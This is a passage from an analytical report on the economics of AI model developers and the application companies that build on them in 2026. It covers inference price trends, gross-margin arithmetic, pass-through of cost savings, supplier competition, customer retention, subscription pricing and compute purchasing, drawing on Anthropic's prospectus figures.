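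Spellbook's new supplier, OpenAI, is also moving into the legal market. *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of OpenAI's strongest model for law firms and legal technology companies. OpenAI presents it partly as something that companies such as Harvey and Legora can build on, which threatens them less than a finished competing product would. But law firms can also use it directly, so even after switching, Spellbook may still depend on a supplier that competes with it.

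### Whether application companies can bargain

Application companies arguably have bargaining power because they can easily replace one model with another. Many businesses already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. Open-weight models add cheaper alternatives. A model supplier that raises its price or starts to compete with its customers risks losing their business.

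The threat to switch is more credible when the application company would lose less by switching. Suppose a rival offers the invented company its $35 of model calls for $28. Switching would raise the company's gross margin from 38% to 45%. But if the rival's model is worse and the company loses more than about 16% of its revenue as customers leave, its gross profit will be lower than before. If customers hardly notice the difference between the models, a company can switch or use the offer to negotiate a discount. If they insist on the best model, it can do neither, and its supplier can charge more.

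Spellbook's move supports the first argument because it shows that a company in a specialised field can shift much of its spending within months. But no figures show whether Spellbook got a lower price or a better margin, and it may have accepted a higher cost to avoid funding a competitor.

Cursor's history gives more support to the second argument. If Cursor did provide close to half of Anthropic's early revenue, it had unusually strong bargaining power, but it still could not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Code. Its margin improved when it moved work to Composer and other cheaper models, which shows that many coding requests do not need the best model. But it still lost money on individual programmers, and its plans for stronger models depended on computing power from SpaceX.

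SpaceX's ownership may give Cursor a different kind of bargaining power. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Asplund. That is $15 billion a year, nearly four times Cursor's annualised revenue in May. SpaceX and Anthropic therefore each have something the other needs, although the computing contracts can end early.

The same change of ownership led another supplier, OpenAI, to give notice on August 28, 2026 that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of November 12 and said it would not provide future models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to past contract violations by Elon Musk's companies, not to competition from Cursor. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of control, and the 11 weeks' notice it gave was the longest the contract allowed.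 An application company in a similar position would have that long to move its customers' work to another model, and its margin afterwards would depend on whether it had already tested one that was good enough.

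## Checking whether cheaper inference raises margins

Cheaper inference raises a company's gross margin only if the company keeps part of the saving. Some of it may go to customers as lower prices, and some may disappear because each task uses more tokens. The arithmetic starts from the margin on one unit of sales:

gross margin = 1 − (cost ÷ price)

At a price of $10 and a cost of $4, the margin is 60%. If both halve, the margin is still 60%, but gross profit per unit falls from $6 to $3, so the company has to sell twice as much to earn the same gross profit.

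Pass-through is the share of a fall in cost that reaches customers as a lower price:

pass-through = fall in price ÷ fall in cost

In each row below, the cost has fallen from $4 to $2.

| Pass-through | New price | Gross profit per unit | Gross margin | Sales volume needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | $8 | 80% | 0.75 times |
| 50% | $9 | $7 | 78% | 0.86 times |
| 100% | $8 | $6 | 75% | Unchanged |
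| 250% | $5 | $3 | 60% | 2 times |
| 300% | $4 | $2 | 50% | 3 times |

A company that passes on the whole $2 still has a higher margin than before, because the same $6 of gross profit is a larger share of a lower price. The margin falls only when the price drops by a larger percentage than the cost.

Growth in tokens per task can cancel the saving from a lower cost per token, even when the price to customers doesn't change. Suppose an application company charges a fixed $10 for a product that uses $4 of tokens. If the cost per token halves but the product needs three times as many tokens, the cost becomes $4 × ½ × 3 = $6, and the margin falls from 60% to 40%. A developer that charges by the token is less exposed because its revenue grows along with its costs.

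### Three trends that are easy to confuse

Claims that AI is getting cheaper, or more expensive, often refer to different things.

| Trend | Example | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed level of ability | The cheapest way to match GPT-4's 2023 test scores | Products that an older standard of model can run |
| Price of the newest model | What Anthropic charges for its latest Opus | Products whose customers insist on the best model |
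| Spending per task | What an agent spends on fixing one software bug | Products with a fixed price per user or per result |

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, and fitted a trend to those prices. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. On the fitted trend, the price of that score fell 40-fold per year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

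That study left out reasoning models because they use extra tokens, which makes comparing token prices misleading. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounted for those tokens by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but there were only 13 data points and the 90% confidence interval includes a rise in cost.

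Some estimates show costs falling faster. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* compares score and cost on two coding benchmarks and finds that costs halve roughly every two months, a 64-fold fall per year. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) grouped models into price tiers and found a much slower fall, with token prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

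| Study | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price at a fixed score, without reasoning models | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | About 5-fold to 12-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* | Cost of a fixed score on coding tasks | About 64-fold |
| Du | Token price within a tier | 1.9-fold for economy models, 1.6-fold for mid-tier |

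The estimate of a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year is the most useful of these for margins, because it accounts for how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same range and calls Epoch's earlier price study less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks.

Even this range averages over very different products. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A company whose application already runs on a basic, cheap model can therefore expect much smaller savings.

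### Why a price fall does not prove a cost fall

A developer can cut prices because its costs have fallen or because it accepts a lower margin, and a price list doesn't show which. Epoch AI did not model the causes of the price falls it measured. It said lower profit margins might explain some of them but that it had found no clear evidence of this.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling inference prices by looking at open-weight models. Any cloud company can run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of serving them. Among open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, since the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. That leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year for better models and software.

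Dividing the overall price fall by the price fall for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much markups shrank. The estimate is 1.15-fold a year on the science questions, where shrinking markups would explain little of the price fall, and 2.5-fold on mathematics, where they would explain a large part of it. However, the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and open-weight providers may also have cut their markups.

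Some savings in serving costs come from spending more on training. A developer can train a small model for longer, or on the outputs of a larger one, so that it matches a model that is more expensive to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Because gross margin excludes training costs, it can rise even if the developer's total computing bill does not fall.

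The fixed-ability studies also compare different models. The $0.12 model that matched GPT-4's score was Phi 4, a much smaller model from Microsoft, so the 300-fold price difference does not mean that GPT-4 itself became 300 times cheaper to run. Developers of proprietary models rarely change an existing model's price, according to *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, so customers usually get the saving only when they switch to a newer model.

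### What the newest models cost

Prices for the newest models have not fallen steadily. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the previous version's price, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The company kept those prices for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes Opus 5 as a response to price pressure from OpenAI and Chinese developers, although Anthropic improved the model instead of lowering its token price.

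Larger price changes followed in the second half of 2026. The July prices below come from *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook analyst note, and from the blog of a programmer who tracks model prices (Willison, 2026). The later prices come from Willison and Sacra.

| Product line | Output price per million tokens, July 2026 | Latest output price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
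| Anthropic's Fable | $50 (Fable 5) | $40 (Fable 5.2) | −20% |
| Anthropic's Opus | $25 (Opus 4.8) | $20 (Opus 5.5) | −20% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $10 (GPT-6.2 Sol) | −67% |
| OpenAI's Luna | $6 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.50 (GPT-6 Luna) | −92% |
| Google's main Gemini model | $12 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $20 (Gemini 4 Carbon, from December 1) | +67% |

OpenAI cut Sol's price by 67%, but its strongest generally available model cost a third more per output token in November than in July. This is because OpenAI had introduced a more expensive line, Astra, at $50 per million output tokens and later cut it to $40. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $10 but announced at launch that the price would double on December 1, so the launch price was a misleading guide to Google's costs.

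A price cut can also be larger than the headline input and output prices suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices were 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its price for cached input fell by 60%, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. Re-reading cached context made up 59.5% of the cost of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied. With that mix of costs, the same work would cost about 44% less.

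### Spending per task

Token prices and spending per task can move in opposite directions. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell by about two-thirds, which implies that each output token cost nearly three times as much.

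Costs have risen for customers who always use the strongest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. They explain that if token prices drop tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, running the new record holder costs ten times as much as running the old one did.

Even models with the same token price can cost very different amounts to use. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, publishes what it spends to run its set of benchmarks on each one. Willison's posts give these totals from October 2026:

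| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $10 | $2,407 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $7,260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $8,708 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $5,324 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | $13,129 |

GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost five times as much as Sonnet's, but its whole run cost 27% less. The models ran at their highest effort settings, so the cost gaps would probably be different for routine work.

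An application company should also ask why its token use is growing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes. A model may spend more tokens on the same task to get a better result, or customers may give it bigger tasks, which take more tokens. Customers may accept a higher price for a job that replaces a day of someone's work instead of an hour, but they have little reason to pay more just because a new model uses more tokens on the same job.

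Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The token price fell by only 20%, so the model must also have used about 25% fewer tokens per task, assuming the same mix of input, output and cached tokens.

Suppose Anthropic used to charge $1.00 for a task that cost $0.40 to serve, and now charges $0.60 for the same task with Opus 5.5. If the task uses a quarter fewer tokens and the cost per token has not changed, it now costs $0.30 to serve, and the margin falls from 60% to 50%. If the cost per token has also fallen by 20%, the task costs $0.24 and the margin stays at 60%. Gross profit per task still drops from $0.60 to $0.36, so customers would have to run two-thirds more tasks to keep total gross profit the same.

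The invented application company from earlier spends $35 of every $100 in revenue on model calls. If those calls all became 40% cheaper, it would save $14 and its margin would rise from 38% to 52%, provided that it kept its prices the same and its customers didn't ask for more.

### Anthropic's $600 million of price cuts

Anthropic estimates that it lost about $600 million in revenue to lower prices between the second and third quarters of 2026. The estimate covers "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts", according to the amended prospectus, as quoted by Nolan. Revenue still rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion because customers used the models much more.

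At the old prices, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.56 billion, so the price cuts amount to about 3.4%. Usage, measured at the old prices, grew by about 52%, and compute and infrastructure expense grew by about 77%. Anthropic therefore charged about 3% less for each unit of usage and spent about 17% more on computing for it.

Anthropic's prices fell in a quarter when its average computing cost rose. Some of the extra spending may have gone to research, so the calculation doesn't prove that serving a request became more expensive. But it shows why falling API prices are poor evidence of rising margins.

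The $5 billion of short-term compute pushed costs up. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's statement that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, it accounted for about $1.7 billion of the quarter's expense, nearly three times the effect of the price cuts. Without the premium, revenue would have been 2.07 times compute expense, almost the same as the second quarter's 2.08.

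The $600 million covers only part of the price cuts in 2026, since Fable 5.2 did not come out until November. Usage-based sales provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. If prices for all of that usage fell by 20%, customers would have to use 25% more to keep that revenue the same.

### Who keeps the saving

Under strong competition, sellers pass savings on to customers, sometimes cutting prices before their own costs have fallen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all charge $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for their small models, at least for shorter prompts. They use different models and hardware, so their serving costs are unlikely to be the same, and they are probably basing their prices on each other's. The company with the lowest costs then keeps a margin, while the others have to reduce their costs or accept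 smaller margins.

Rolfes argues that price cuts of this size must come out of margins, because a 4-fold cut from one generation to the next exceeds the 2-fold to 3-fold fall in serving costs that a new generation brings. Rolfes estimates that a leading model costs $6–8 per million output tokens to serve, and uses the $7 midpoint to calculate gross margins of 72% for Opus 4.8 (priced at $25), −17% for GPT-5.6 Luna ($6) and −65% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ($4.25).

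The estimate for Opus is plausible, but the negative ones are weak because they assume that a small model costs as much to serve as a large one. At GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.50, the same method would give a margin of −1,300%. Luna much more likely costs far less to serve than the assumed $7. Some small models may still sell below cost on purpose, but a price list alone cannot show which ones.

**Scarce capacity** lets a developer keep more of the saving from cheaper inference. If customers want more tokens than the developer can produce, a more efficient model lets it sell more tokens from the same chips, and it has little reason to cut the price. A developer with $100 million of sales and $40 million of server rental costs would raise its margin from 60% to 80% by doubling output on the same servers at the same price.

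Chip owners may then charge more rent. Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and buys more expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeds its plans, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Suppliers of short-term capacity probably received some of the benefit of more efficient models in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, so its margin could rise even without further efficiency gains.

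When tokens get cheaper, the seller of a flat subscription keeps the saving at first because the monthly fee does not change. If a $100 plan costs $40 to serve and the cost per token halves, the margin rises from 60% to 80%. It falls back to 60% if the subscriber then uses twice as many tokens.

Sellers may also hand the saving back as a larger allowance. In October 2026, Anthropic gave subscribers on its $100, $200 and $500 plans monthly API credits equal to their fee, and OpenAI soon matched the offer, as Willison reported. Suppose the $100 plan now costs $20 to serve and each dollar of API credits costs 20 cents to honour. A subscriber who uses all the credits adds $20 of cost, which brings the margin from 80% back to 60%. That subscriber has received the whole saving, but an analyst who looked only at subscription prices would find no pass-through because the fee is still $100. The credits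 cost Anthropic less if many subscribers leave them unused, but it also loses revenue when subscribers use them for API calls they would otherwise have paid for.

Improving service for free users can use up savings in the same way. Rolfes expected consumer companies to respond to cheaper inference by improving their free versions before they cut subscription prices. Google improved its free version in November by adding the new Gemini 4 Hydrogen model.

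### Competition from open-weight models

Competition from open-weight models limits how much of the savings from cheaper inference a proprietary developer can keep. If open-weight models are priced close to what they cost to run, the developer of a proprietary model of similar quality has to offer something extra to charge more.

Gundlach and colleagues found that by late 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium cost, while proprietary models mostly held the highest scores. The gap at the top later narrowed. In October 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by November 4. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Kimi cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price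 of Opus 5.5.

These releases seem to affect proprietary prices, though the evidence is mostly about timing. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* suggests that cheap open models may explain an unusually sharp drop in prices around May 2024. Proprietary models can also be cheaper than open ones. At its launch price, Gemini 4 Argon cost about a third less to run on Artificial Analysis' benchmarks than Kimi K3, the open-weight model that preceded K3.1 Pro.

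Sellers of expensive models reply that customers pay for finished work, and that a failure costs much more than the tokens. Rolfes gives a worked example of this argument:

cost per completed task = (token cost per attempt + cost of a failure × failure rate) ÷ success rate

The example assumes that each failed attempt wastes $17 of an employee's time. Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so a completed task costs $2.56. Muse Spark costs about $0.13 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time, so a completed task costs $5.83.

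The result depends heavily on the assumed success rates. Muse Spark would match Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. The same calculation with newer prices shows that a token discount is worth little when failures are expensive. An attempt costs $0.48 on Opus 5.5 and $0.24 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time, Kimi has to succeed 88.8% of the time to be as cheap overall with expensive failures. If a failure costs only $1, Kimi needs a success rate of about 75%.

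Customers appear to divide their work along these lines. Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison, wrote in August 2026 that programmers had started to think about which model should do which work, because Fable was excellent but very expensive and cheaper models were good enough for most code. According to Sacra, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third that month by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But after OpenAI's 80% price cut, an output token from Opus sold for about 20 times as much as one from Luna, so Opus could have earned more revenue from far fewer tokens.

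The price changes since July also suggest that the best models can still sell at a premium. Luna's output price fell by 92%, compared with 20% for Fable. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the prices of their most expensive generally available models by 20% in November, although Rolfes had argued in July that premium sellers could hold their prices. Unless the cost of serving those models fell by at least as much, the margin on each token fell.

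## Deciding how much margin a model developer should give up for growth

A developer that accepts a lower margin now may earn more later if doing so brings in customers who stay. It can give up margin by offering free use, generous subscriptions, or low introductory prices, or by buying computing capacity early or at a premium.

### The retention test

The gross profit a developer gives up now has to be less than the later gross profit it gains. Suppose a developer gives up $30 to win a customer who will bring in $20 of gross profit a year, starting a year later. If the same share of customers stays each year, the expected return is:

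expected return = yearly gross profit × retention ÷ (1 − retention)

At 80% yearly retention, the return is $20 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = $80, so the offer makes money. At 40%, the return is about $13 and the offer loses money. The offer breaks even at 60%.

| Change to the example | Return at 80% retention | Return at 40% retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $13 |
| Discounting later profit by 10% a year | $53 | $11 |
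| Rivals' price cuts halve the yearly gross profit | $40 | $7 |
| Gross profit from each remaining customer grows 10% a year | $133 | $14 |

None of these changes reverses the result at either retention rate. At 40% retention, gross profit from each remaining customer would have to grow by 83% a year for the developer to recover its $30.

The developer also has to allow for customers who would have come anyway. If it makes the offer to 100 customers, it gives up $3,000. At 80% retention, the offer pays for itself only if at least 38 of them would not have come without it.

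According to PitchBook, OpenAI keeps 88% of its business customers after a year but 59% of its subscribers, so the two groups fall on either side of the 60% line. In the example, those rates give a return of $147 for business customers and $29 for subscribers.

### Free use

PitchBook puts the cost of serving ChatGPT's free users at $2.9 billion, which is about 22% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to Sacra. That would cover about a third of the estimated cost, before subtracting the expense of selling the advertisements.

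OpenAI's projection of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 looks out of reach. Even if advertisements had earned at August's rate since launch, they would have brought in less than $0.6 billion by the end of August, and OpenAI would have needed nearly six times that rate for the rest of the year. PitchBook is also sceptical of the company's projection of $100 billion by 2030, because Google took around 17 years to reach that level and Meta around 15.

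The rest of the return has to come from free users who later subscribe. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. At the 70% compute margin that OpenAI reached in October 2025, that leaves $168 after compute costs. If 41% of subscribers leave each year, the average subscriber contributes about $410 after compute costs before leaving. To recover $2.9 billion, OpenAI would need about 7 million extra subscribers a year, or 0.8% of its free users.

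That seems achievable. OpenAI had 55 million paying subscribers in early 2026, so if they leave at the same rate, it has to win about 23 million a year to keep that total steady. Free use pays for itself if roughly a third of those new subscribers would not have subscribed without it. The return is much weaker on ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan that launched in India and expanded worldwide in January 2026. At the US price of $8 a month, OpenAI would need about 18 million extra subscribers a year to break even, although it can also show them ads.

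### Generous subscriptions and introductory prices

Individuals and businesses can pay very different prices for the same tokens. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, describes paying $100 a month for a plan from each company, while enterprise customers now pay API prices. A subscription can look heavily subsidised next to those prices and still cover its serving cost:

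subscription margin = 1 − (usage at API prices ÷ fee) × (1 − API margin)

Suppose a subscriber pays $100 and uses tokens that would cost $300 through the API. If the developer's API margin is 80%, serving those tokens costs $60, and the subscription has a 40% margin. If the API margin is 60%, serving them costs $120, and the developer loses $20.

Anthropic appears to have room for generous subscription plans. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That gives a gross margin of 85%, which probably explains the figure in the title of Palazzolo's newsletter. If API calls alone had that margin, someone on a $100 plan could use about $670 of tokens at API prices before Anthropic lost money serving them. The true limit may be lower, because the $2.4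 billion may leave out costs that Anthropic records elsewhere, such as partners' fees.

PitchBook's estimate that OpenAI loses $40–50 a month on each paying user is poor evidence that subscriptions are subsidised, because PitchBook spreads the whole company's costs, including research and free use, over 55 million subscribers. The compute margin suggests that the average paying user more than covers the cost of running the models.

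A generous usage allowance costs a developer more when chips are scarce, because it takes capacity that could have served paying API customers. Forrester describes AI usage as still partly subsidised, but notes that Anthropic had added usage limits, which frustrated many customers.

Whether an introductory price pays off also depends on how many customers would have paid full price. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $10 per million output tokens, half the price it would charge from December 1. Suppose the model costs $4 per million output tokens to serve. Gross profit is then $6 per million at the launch price and $16 at the full price. Google profits from customers who join because of the discount, but gives up $10 per million tokens on those who would have paid $20. The discount pays for itself during the launch period if the customers it attracts account for more than 62.5% of usage.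 If every customer then stays for an equally long period at full price, about 31% is enough. Customers who pay by use can leave on the day the price goes up, so the developer quickly finds out whether the discount worked.

### Capacity bought early or at a premium

Developers have to order most of their computing capacity a year or more in advance. If they order too much, they pay for idle chips. If they order too little, they have to turn customers away or rent more expensive capacity at short notice. Ordering one more unit in advance is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is higher than this:

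break-even chance = long-term price ÷ cost of being without the unit

If short-term capacity costs 50% more than long-term capacity, the break-even chance is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%. If no short-term capacity is available and each dollar of computing supports $3 of revenue, a developer loses $3 for each dollar of computing it lacks, and the break-even chance falls to 33%. So scarce chips and high margins are both reasons to order early. The rule ignores the risk of bankruptcy, which limits how far a developer can follow it.

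In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on more expensive short-term compute, just over half of its compute and infrastructure expense. Without it, that expense would have fallen from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $4.9 billion, while revenue grew by $5.4 billion. Anthropic probably could not have served that growth with less computing unless it had made its models much more efficient or taken chips away from research. The additional revenue slightly exceeded the full cost of the short-term compute, so if the growth depended on that compute, the purchase roughly paid for itself within the quarter, before any later sales to the same customers.

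A developer may also pay a higher price for compute in return for the right to cancel the contract. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run until January and March 2027. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier of its short-term compute, but Cape Fear Advisors cites a press report that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind about $5 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. The notice period protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity while Anthropic still needs it.

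### The developers' case

In a November 2025 post quoted by the technology news site CIOL, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the risk of having too little computing power is "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too ...". He pointed out that OpenAI was already limiting how much customers could use its products. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reports that he also said shortages were forcing OpenAI and its competitors to delay new features. If demand already exceeds capacity, new chips bring in revenue as soon as they start running.

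Developers can't count on buying the capacity later. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). All three supply Anthropic with computing and compete with it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives more weight to the danger of buying too much computing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that he described a "real dilemma" in having to invest in data centres years ahead without knowing how quickly AI would produce economic value. According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic tried to buy only as much computing as it could pay for even in a 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than 90% of the outcomes it considers possible.

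Amodei explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 why Anthropic had bought enough computing to serve strong growth, but not a full tenfold increase. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

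Demand then exceeded even the tenfold path, which would have put annualised revenue at about $68 billion at the end of October 2026. Sacra estimates that the actual figure was $80 billion. Anthropic's caution left it short of capacity, and the consequences included paying a premium for short-term compute.

Still, growth slowed sharply later in the year. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, an annual growth rate of about 2.3-fold. A company that had bought enough computing capacity for tenfold growth in 2027 would have good reason to worry that it had bought too much.

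Amodei also described how margin protects a developer that misjudges demand. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing, half to serve customers and half for training. The half that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower, the developer can use the spare chips for research, but it still pays $100 billion. The first row below uses his numbers, and the others show what happens if the developer lowers its prices.

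| Revenue per $1 of serving compute | Gross margin | Profit if half the compute serves customers | Fall in demand that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 67% | $50 billion | 33% |
| $2.50 | 60% | $25 billion | 20% |
| $2.00 | 50% | $0 | None |

A price cut of one-sixth halves the profit and leaves the developer much less able to survive a bad forecast, so the cut has to bring in enough extra demand to make up for both. Anthropic had more protection than this developer in the first half of 2026, when it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of direct costs.

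A larger business can also pay for better models. Amodei said that a developer that stopped training new models would fall behind and lose its customers. But he did not think this justified unlimited spending. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% provides only 1.4 times as much research compute, and each extra dollar brings a smaller improvement than the last. Beyond some point, the money is better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

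A model developer that loses its lead can also lose much of its market share. PitchBook, using data from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% in about 18 months, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. Some of the 2026 data are interpolated, but the shift is large. The developers conclude that a leader should give up margin to stay ahead. However, the same figures show how quickly customers can switch, and OpenAI's free version, with hundreds of millions of users, did not prevent its loss of business share.

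### The case against

The first objection is that concessions may attract customers who leave as soon as a rival offers a better model or a lower price. The developer then subsidizes the customer's first months, and a competitor earns the later profit.

Rivals can also match a price cut, in which case nobody gains customers. Suppose two developers each have 50 customers, who each bring in $20 of gross profit a year. If one cuts its annual price by $5 and wins 25 customers from the other, its gross profit rises from $1,000 to $1,125. If the rival then matches the cut and wins them back, both end up with $750. OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer of API credits to subscribers soon after it appeared, so a developer should expect rivals to respond this way.

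Investors' money can hide weak demand as well. A developer that charges $100 for computing that costs it $150 may see its revenue double without learning whether customers would pay the full cost. With enough funding, it can put off finding out for years. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 42 times PitchBook's estimate of its annual spending on free users.

This objection applies less to Anthropic's sales, because a company with an 85% gross margin is not selling below cost on average. But investors' money can also reach a developer through its customers. While Cursor had a negative gross margin, its investors were in effect paying for some of the tokens it bought from Anthropic and others. Cursor would have bought fewer tokens if the investors had stopped paying and it had raised its prices.

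Some businesses doubt that AI is worth what they spend on it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites the consulting firm Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after companies invested in AI. Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The report came out in June, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. Any customers who cut back were too few to stop the growth, though their doubts may have slowed it.

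### Retention at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus provides strong evidence that customers spend more over time. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo, which means that a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. Investors in ordinary software companies consider anything over 120% good.

Most of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If Anthropic measured retention on quarterly revenue, existing customers accounted for roughly three-quarters of that quarter's revenue. Anthropic has probably earned back many times the margin it gave up to win those customers in 2025.

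However, net revenue retention does not show how many customers left. If ten customers each spend $1, then five leave and the other five increase their spending to $18 each, total revenue rises from $10 to $90. Net revenue retention is 900%, even though half of the customers left. The retention test should include both net revenue retention and the share of customers who stay, because a ninefold increase can't continue for long, and future returns will depend more on whether customers stay.

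The period also covers a year in which Anthropic often had the preferred models for coding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower growth in the third quarter to Anthropic's models being less impressive than competitors' at the time. Many users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was well received. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the summer. Revenue kept rising, so the quarter shows that new spending can shift quickly between developers, but not that customers left in large numbers.

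Anthropic may choose to give up some customers. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7–2.3 billion. If it enforces its rules more strictly, it will lose some of that revenue even if those customers are satisfied.

### Concentration

Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did in 2025. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that the company's two biggest customers each provided 12% of revenue that year. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10% of revenue.

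The top five customers' share of revenue was about 25% over those nine months, but it appears to have fallen during the year. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five provided 21%. If the same five companies were the largest throughout, their share in the first half was about 29%.

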